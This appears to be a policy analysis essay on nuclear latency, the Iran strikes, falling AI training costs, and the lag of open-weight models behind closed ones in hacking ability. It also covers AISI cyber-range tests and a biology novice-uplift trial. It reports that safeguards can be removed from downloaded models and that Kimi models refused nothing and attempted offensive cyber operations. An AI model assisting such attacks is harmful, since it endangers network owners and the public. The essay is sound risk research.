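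The other results follow the same pattern. Latent states with restrained programmes had fewer crises, their rivals were less likely to build bombs, and those that were US allies eventually hosted more American troops. Unrestrained programmes deterred crises and conflict much less reliably, and brought arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

The test of agreement is only indirect evidence about deterrence, because voting at the United Nations is very different from deciding to bomb a country. Measuring restraint is a more serious problem, because Fuhrmann coded what each latent state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals believed it was doing. Officials in a single government often disagree about that. Fuhrmann therefore relies more on twenty case studies than on the statistics. Governments with few enemies can also show restraint more easily, so a peaceful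 region may explain some of the good results.

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency by itself provides few security benefits. Their finding and Fuhrmann's could both be right, because the gains of restrained states and the losses of unrestrained ones would partly cancel out in an average.

### The attacks on Iran

Iran was a hard test of the theory. When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and set off a regional war, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. It had halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 but kept the option of building a bomb, a strategy specialists call hedging. Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran, describes how Iranian leaders first used this position and then came to fear it.

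Until the spring of 2024, Iran's leaders seem to have thought of the nuclear programme as an asset. In January the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. The United States twice held its European partners back from censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would expand the programme in response. In April Israel struck Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. The officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites then warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Iranian officials had never before openly threatened to build a bomb. In a limited reply, Israel destroyed air defences near a nuclear site but did not attack the site itself.

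Over the next six months Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missiles. These losses made the nuclear programme both more important to Iran and easier to attack. Iranian officials mostly stopped threatening to build a bomb, while scientists quietly did research that would help them make one faster. That research was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack Iran in June 2025. The United States joined in and bombed two underground enrichment plants. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the strikes set back Iran's ability to build a weapon but did not eliminate it. In February 2026 Israel and the United States launched a larger attack, this time to bring down the government.

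Brewer argues that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and should have succeeded. It could make fissile material and had a great deal at stake. US and Israeli intelligence believed that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb. Yet Iran became less secure during the war even as its nuclear ability grew.

Two months before the June strikes, however, Fuhrmann had written that Iran was well placed technically, but that some US and Israeli officials thought it was set on building a bomb. That perception ruled out deterrence by proliferation and led to calls for an attack. Iran therefore counts against the theory if restraint means what a state's leaders have decided, but fits it if restraint means what rivals believe. The version based on belief makes more sense as an account of deterrence, but it is harder to test, because anyone who knows that an attack took place can easily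 conclude that the attacker must have expected a bomb. In this case, at least, Fuhrmann recorded the perception before the attack.

Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, thinks that a state has most leverage when it can make fissile material but is not so close to a bomb that its assurances lose all credibility. By 2023 Iran was well past that point. Volpe focused more on threats meant to win concessions than on those meant to prevent attacks, but Brewer finds that his argument fits Iran. Sneider, in *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy*, calls the war a verdict on latency and warns that Japan and South Korea may also be close enough to a bomb to alarm their adversaries but not close enough to deter them. Writing after the war in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands well placed,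 since they can make fissile material and few foreigners think they are racing to a bomb. But all three are US allies, so if nobody attacks them, latency may have little to do with it.

Iran's latency was also only one influence on the outcome. In Brewer's view, Israel spared the main nuclear sites in October 2024 chiefly because Washington urged it to, and a new US administration lifted that restraint. Israel also had excellent intelligence, so it was confident it would notice a rush to build a bomb in time to stop it. An attacker would be less confident if states became better at hiding what they were doing.

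### Whether AI could help states hide a bomb programme

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may shorten the path from a civilian nuclear programme to a bomb and make it harder to detect. A general-purpose model could supply some of the practical expertise in weapon design and enrichment that a government now has to recruit. Combined with 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools, it might let a state make sensitive parts in smaller workshops and buy fewer of them abroad. Allison and Herzog acknowledge a more optimistic view, that states will struggle to absorb new technology as they often have before. They also accept that AI advice can't remove the physical limits on producing uranium or plutonium.

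Their model is a race between two indices. *P* stands for the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and starts at 20. *D* stands for the technologies that help others detect it and starts at 50. The gap between them is the Relative Advantage Index,

*RAI* = *P* − *D*

which starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. *P* follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling of 120, while *D* rises in steps, because governments tend to improve inspections only after a crisis. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap:

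*chance of detection* = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × *RAI*))

Detection is almost certain when *P* is far behind, but its probability falls to 10 per cent when *P* is far ahead. Allison and Herzog assume that a state somewhere in the world secretly tries to build a bomb about once every twenty years.

The six scenarios combine three speeds of AI progress with two detection policies. Under the ordinary policy, *D* gains five points in year three and four in year seven. Under the "moonshot" policy, it gains 32 points by year six. Allison and Herzog then reran the scenarios with opportunism, in which states attempt up to four times as many secret programmes once *P* is far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

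| Early doubling time of *P* | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months ("limited AI") | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months ("disruptive AI") | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months ("transformative AI") | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

These figures follow almost directly from the assumptions, mainly those about when *P* overtakes *D* and how often states attempt a programme. Detection becomes much less likely once *P* overtakes *D*, so each year after that adds roughly 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected programmes. With a doubling time of 25 months and ordinary detection, *P* overtakes *D* after about 4.4 years and stays ahead for the remaining 5.6. Multiplying 5.6 by 0.045 gives 0.25, very close to the full model's 0.26.

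Nobody has measured either of those things. The starting values of 20 and 50 reflect a general belief that detectors are ahead today. The seven-month doubling time describes progress in AI generally, and no one has shown that the ability to conceal a centrifuge plant improves at that rate. The attempt rate assumes ten capable states with a 0.5 per cent chance each per year, which roughly matches the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991. The figures for opportunism, which have the largest effect, are supported only by their plausibility. Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. Used that way, it is a reasonable basis for arguing that detection should be improved early, because new sensors help much less once concealment is ahead.

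### What latency would mean for AI itself

A dangerous AI capability might also have a latent stage. To identify it, we would need to find the AI equivalents of fissile material, the time needed to build a weapon, and the visible decision to arm.

Klyman and Piliero compare advanced chips to uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing. By that comparison, a data centre is like an enrichment plant, and a model's weights are like the enriched uranium it produces. The comparison fits data centres well but fits weights poorly because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. It is weaker still for biological attacks, which also require materials and laboratory skill. In those attacks, an AI model is more like a hired weapons expert than like uranium.

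The time needed to build a weapon depends on where an actor starts. A government that has chips and researchers but no dangerous model needs time to prepare the main training run, then weeks or months to complete it. Someone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model needs only to remove its safeguards. Carrying out the attack may then take a short time for a cyberattack and a long time for anything that involves a laboratory.

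The visible decision to arm is the hardest part of nuclear latency to match in AI. Iran's enemies could watch for enrichment beyond 60 per cent, research on explosives or the exclusion of inspectors. The nearest equivalents in AI are training a model on dangerous material and removing its safeguards, but both happen on computers that also do ordinary work. A developer may also create a dangerous capability without deciding to. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 had been building general-purpose products.

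| Feature of nuclear latency | State with chips and researchers | Holder of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input that others can see | Large data centres | None, only a file and the hardware to run it |
| Time between ability and use | Weeks or months of training, plus preparation | Very little, unless the attack needs physical materials |
| A visible decision to arm | Partly, if outsiders learn what the state is training | Almost none |
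| A way to prove restraint | Inspection of data centres, in principle | None that others could check |

Under Fuhrmann's theory, a downloaded model is unlikely to work as a deterrent. A government can show it is serious by building an expensive enrichment plant, but downloading a file costs too little to send that signal. The holder also can't reassure others by deleting a copy, since there may be another, so outsiders can't estimate *r*, the chance of an attack that will come regardless. Most people who download models don't want to deter or attack anyone, and the few who do plan an attack are hard for governments to tell apart from the rest until they start to act.

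A state with chips and talent but no dangerous system is a much closer match to a latent nuclear state such as Japan. Its data centres are big enough for others to notice, it would need time to repurpose them, and it could threaten to do so if attacked. But it would have to give up more than Japan does. Japan forgoes only work on nuclear explosives, which has no civilian use. A state that wanted to stay clearly short of a dangerous AI capability might have to forgo better general-purpose models, which are valuable to its economy. If it trained them anyway, its rivals would have to judge its intentions from very little evidence. The United States and Israel faced a similar problem with Iran, even though they had years of inspection reports and the technology was well understood.

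States also have to work for years to reach nuclear latency. With AI, a state can become latent without doing anything new, because better algorithms let it do more each year with the data centres it already has. Like Belgium in the early 1980s, it might then be able to build something dangerous while nobody was paying attention.

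## How a fixed AI capability gets cheaper and spreads

Pilz and colleagues, who treat AI performance as a function of the money invested in training, split that function into two parts, one for chips and one for algorithms. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, and the price-performance of the hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations *b* the money buys:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

The efficiency of the algorithms, *f*ₐ, determines the performance *p* that those operations produce:

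*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

A fixed AI capability gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a 1.41-fold increase each year. Algorithms improved faster. From 2012 to 2022, the number of operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, halved every nine months, a 2.52-fold reduction each year. The two gains multiply because the developer needs fewer operations and pays less for each. Together they cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

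### The access effect and the performance effect

Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that every actor, including the current leaders, can get better performance from the same budget.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers with fixed budgets: a leading laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with capability X. The first gain in efficiency puts X within reach of the laboratory, the second within reach of the company, and the third within reach of the individual. By then the laboratory has benefited from two more gains and may have found another capability, Y, that the others can't afford, so it stays ahead even though each capability soon spreads to the others.

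The laboratory can lose its lead if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them. At a ceiling, the performance effect stops but the access effect continues, so the followers catch up. There can also be a practical ceiling, where performance keeps rising but no longer changes what the model can do. For example, a cheap model that screens text may already catch most harmful phrases, so a better model would barely improve the filter.

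A dangerous capability may also have a practical limit. Once a model can reliably break into a badly protected network, a stronger model is of little extra use to someone attacking that network. The leader's advantage then matters only if the leader can use it for defence, and Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in every field. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

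### How long a small budget has to wait

The model shows the direction of change but not its speed. To estimate the speed, suppose that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls by the same factor *g* every year. If the cost is *C*₀ today, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

Someone with a budget *B* can afford the model when *C*(*t*) has fallen to *B*, which takes

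*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln(*g*)

Pilz and colleagues cite a reported cost of up to $100 million for training GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in 2023, so that is a reasonable starting point. The table shows how long the cost of the same capability would take to fall to $1 million, which a small company or a well-funded group might have, and to $10,000, which many individuals could raise. All three rows assume that hardware improves 1.41-fold a year. The top row uses the rate of algorithmic progress measured for image classifiers, and the other two assume faster progress.

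| Yearly gain from algorithms | *g* | Wait for a $1 million budget | Wait for a $10,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52-fold | 3.6 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 6-fold | 8.5 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |

Each tenfold increase in the starting cost delays access for a given budget by ln(10)/ln(*g*) years, which is about 19 months when *g* is 4.2 and 13 months when it is 8.5. A model that cost $1 billion to train would therefore come within reach of the same budgets only a year or two after one that cost $100 million.

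Actual prices give a rough check on *g*. The image classifier's training cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, which implies a *g* of about 3.8. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a *g* of about 3.2. Both figures are close to the top row of the table.

Recent progress may have been faster. The research group Epoch AI scores models on a general capability index and estimates the compute used to train some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Less than six months later, in January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many.

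That ratio is unsuitable as a yearly rate in the formula. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the two scores have wide margins of error. The companies also differ in ways besides the dates of their models. A follower can save compute by learning from the leader's results, without any general improvement in algorithms. Still, the comparison suggests that the slow rows may overstate the wait for some developers.

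The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and it assumes that everyone can use the latest algorithms. Leading companies increasingly keep their algorithms secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New algorithms now reach other developers mostly through leaks, independent discovery and employees changing jobs, so *g* may be lower for a small group than for a leading company.

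Some capabilities were never expensive. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. A similar tool that helped someone develop a biological weapon would have a low *C*₀, so the wait might be short or zero.

### Why the best models still get more expensive

While the cost of matching GPT-3 fell tenfold, the cost of building the best available model rose about twentyfold, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $100 million for GPT-4. These trends are compatible because the best model of 2023 could do much more than the best model of 2020. Leading developers spend their efficiency savings, and much more, on building more capable models. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest investors have doubled their training spending about every two years.

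If leading developers multiply their spending by *s* each year, the time a developer with a fixed budget must wait to match the newest model grows by ln(*s*)/ln(*g*) years every year. If spending doubles every two years and *g* is 4.2, the wait grows by about three months each year. A small developer who trains everything from scratch can therefore eventually reach any past capability, but falls further behind the current one.

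The newest AI systems are becoming easier to control because fewer companies can afford to compete. But the capabilities those companies had three years earlier are becoming cheaper and harder to control, so a government that looks only at the price of the newest systems might wrongly conclude that AI as a whole is becoming easier to control.

### Getting a capability without training it

Even in the fastest row of the table, someone with $10,000 waits more than four years. In practice few people with that budget would train the model themselves, because an actor needs only the cheapest of several routes:

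*cost threshold* = min(*train*, *download*, *distil*, *steal*, *rent*)

Each term includes whatever hardware and skill the route requires. If any term falls, the cost threshold can fall too, even if training stays just as expensive.

Open release makes the largest difference because users then pay only to run the model, though this can still require powerful hardware. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up three terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A user would have to buy or rent a cluster of specialised chips.

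Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. Someone who runs a model at home, so that no hosting company sees the requests, therefore gives up a year or less of progress.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, collects the best answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the teacher's weights and may need only a customer account to query it. Distillation avoids much of the trial and error that went into the teacher, though the developer still needs a capable base model and plenty of compute.

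The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the US company Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking. If Moonshot collected mostly answers about general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have had few examples of cyberattacks to learn from. This is plausible, but weak hacking scores are poor evidence of distillation because a model can be bad at hacking for many other reasons.

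If the explanation is right, a developer can slow the spread of a dangerous capability by making sure its model never demonstrates that capability to customers. The protection would be partial, because a student model that has learned strong programming skills can more easily learn the rest from other sources.

Theft is the only route that gives an outsider the leading developer's own model, and it involves no wait. Pilz and colleagues think that competitors, governments and major terrorist groups might attempt it. The cost of theft depends on how well a laboratory protects its files and hardly at all on what the model cost to train, so better algorithms and chips don't make theft cheaper, though they do make the stolen model cheaper to run.

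Renting, which means paying a company to run the model, takes almost no money or hardware, and customers get a new model as soon as the company offers it. The company's safeguards still apply, but their strength varies. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In that case, renting restricted users little more than downloading the model would have.

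### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

For most small actors, then, the useful number is the open-weight lag, which is how long a capability takes to reach an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one. AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

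The study used two kinds of test. In one, the models attempted 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that suited a technical person with little security experience to 8 that suited experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older.

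The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

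The span from four to seven months therefore mostly reflects the difference between short and long tasks. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

In April 2026, shortly before these tests, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI noted that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

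A joint UK and US test suggested at first that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models in cyberattack ability. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, which asks a model to build working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US models managed to run their own code on the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

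Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten tries. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten. This illustrates the access effect on a fixed task, since the leading models had already become reliable at the attack when a model that anyone would soon be able to download first completed it. The simulated company had no staff or software actively defending it, so the result applies to small and weakly defended networks.

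The jump did spread before the end of the year. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI reached a comparable conclusion about a different model in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, although Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's hacking ability. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5.

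*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same software tools and had no internet connection in the tests. But AISI switched off the safeguards of Mythos 5 and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and Kimi refused nothing.

AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while freely available models had become more capable. Neither model completed the hardest of the three ranges. Closed models had also improved by then. A few days earlier, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built.

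### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI measures the lag with a capabilities index that combines results from tests in many subjects into one score per model. In October 2025 it put the best open-weight models three months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap of about 7 points. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for models released since January.

In the same data, for example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by the central estimates. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range is about 148 to 159, so its true score could be above Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 or below the 150 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The lag of any single model is therefore very uncertain, and the average over several models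 is more informative.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
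|---|---|---|
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

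None of these estimates concerns biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement about how far open-weight models lag comes from which skill is measured. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, in eWeek, reports Z.ai's own results for its open-weight model GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, a test of detecting vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so there was no lag. But GLM-5.3 lagged on ExploitBench, where it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%, and in a six-hour test of developing attacks, where it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

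The near tie on CyberGym could be a ceiling effect. When a test has become easy for the best models, their scores bunch near the top and the test no longer separates them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every past model with one set of benchmarks because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An old one makes the gap look closed, while on a very new one all but the latest models may score close to zero. Part of an apparent trend may therefore come from the age of the test.

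The measured lag also depends on when the models are compared. Developers release models in bursts, so the lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. When researchers tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, closed models had just improved sharply and open ones had not yet made a similar gain. A comparison made in November would have looked quite different. The starting date is also debatable. Researchers usually count from a closed model's release, but its developer had the capability before that, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders.

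Testers also make choices that favour the closed models. UK AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. UK AISI and CAISI also disabled the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to measure capability, but ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards. A weaker model that refuses nothing may already be the best one available to a criminal whom the closed models refuse to help.

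These differences make it hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate for hacking fell between 2025 and July 2026 and then stayed level, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four. But every estimate in the table is under a year, and the largest recent ones are seven months. For small budgets, the cost formula gives a much longer wait, measured in years, so a person with $10,000 will usually be able to download a capability long before they can afford to train it.

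### What it costs to run a model

In AISI's July study, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some runs got further than others, so these prices are not for the same result.

The comparison is fairer on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. Prices also reflect how much profit a company wants to make.

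An attacker cares about the cost of a success, which depends on reliability. If one run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the expected cost of a success is

*c* / *s*

If each run costs $46 and one in ten succeeds, the cost per success is $460. At the same price per run, a model that succeeds five times in ten lowers that to $92. Better reliability can therefore lower the cost of an attack as much as cheaper computing does. Faisal gives a cost of about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December test.

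Harder tasks cost more. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which many individuals can afford. But all of these figures cover only the computing cost of an attack.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, AISI warns that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

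Open-weight models are useful partly because of this same permanence. AISI notes that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. They also let organisations keep their data in-house and allow safety research that needs access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. A recall mechanism that worked against criminals would also take the model away from these users.

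Each open release of a model adds a cheap option that stays available. The developer can keep its next model closed to limit the spread of new capabilities, but this cannot raise the price of those already released. That price will normally keep falling as chips improve. A released model may also become more capable, because users can train it further, connect it to better tools or give it more compute for each answer. A test on the day of release therefore gives a lower bound on what people will eventually be able to do with the model.

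This makes the developer's last check before publication unusually important. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities, which are then discovered only after the model is widely available. If the model is closed, the developer can respond by restricting access. Developers lose that option once the weights are public, and the people who discover the capability may be the ones who want to use it.

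## Who could carry out an attack as costs fall

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so thousands of people may soon have a dangerous capability that only a few companies have today. Most of them could not cause large-scale harm with it even if they wanted to, because an attacker needs more than a model.

### What else an attack requires

| Input | For a cyberattack | For a biological or chemical attack | What AI does to its cost |
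|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A motive, often money | Willingness to kill strangers, usually at great personal risk | Almost nothing directly |
| Knowledge | How computer systems fail | How to make and handle a dangerous agent | Cuts it sharply |
| Practical skill | Mostly work at a computer | Hands-on laboratory work | Cuts it sharply for cyberattacks, modestly so far in laboratories |
| Materials | A computer and a connection | Ingredients, equipment and premises | Very little |
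| Organisation | People to break in and collect the money | People to buy, make and deliver | Replaces some desk workers |
| Secrecy | Hiding digital traces | Hiding purchases and premises as well | Raises or lowers it |

AI's effect on attackers' secrecy is hard to predict. An attacker who works alone has no accomplices who might talk, but used to have nobody to ask for advice. A model can now provide that advice, as Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. But *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that a conversation with a chatbot can give the police a warning or evidence. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home avoids much of that risk.

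An attack works only if every stage of it works. If the stages succeed with probabilities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, each one given that the earlier stages went well, the whole attempt succeeds with probability

*s* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

If an attack has five stages and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Perfect help with one stage only raises that to 6%. But if one stage had a 1% chance of success, perfect help with it would make the whole attack a hundred times more likely to succeed. A model therefore helps attackers most when knowledge is all they lack. Many people are in that position in hacking, but researchers disagree about whether many are in biology and chemistry.

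### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1990s, had money, followers, premises and a wish to kill on a large scale. It tried to make biological weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and failed with both. According to Choussat's *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread weapons, the cult grew its bacteria but didn't understand what it was growing. Its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, but the sarin was too impure to kill as many as it had hoped.

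Choussat probably overstates the case in concluding that better technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. Good advice would have fixed the stages that went wrong, but the cult would still have had to spread a biological agent effectively, which it never came close to doing. It would also have had to ask the right question, and people who don't suspect that their bacteria are harmless may not think to ask whether they are.

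Six years later, someone posted anthrax to two US senators and several media organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 more. Investigators concluded that the sender had very sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to produce highly purified spores, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). An expert with a good laboratory had made a working biological weapon, which Aum had failed to do despite its wealth. Expertise seems to have been scarcer than money or the intent to do harm. Whether an AI model can supply that expertise depends on how much of it people can put into words.

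### Trials of AI help in biology

The largest test of this in a real laboratory ran from June to August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants tried to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help.

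Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Because so few succeeded, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

The more detailed results were slightly better for the AI group. A larger share of that group got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

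Specialists had expected far more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner.

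The trial seemed to show that beginners lacked hands-on skill more than information. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people who asked for the right materials, of whom 12 finished the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method. That makes the success rate 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

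Many of the others went wrong on a question they could have answered entirely at a computer, and the models often answered it badly. Some of these participants might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41% is the most favourable reading. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a current model.

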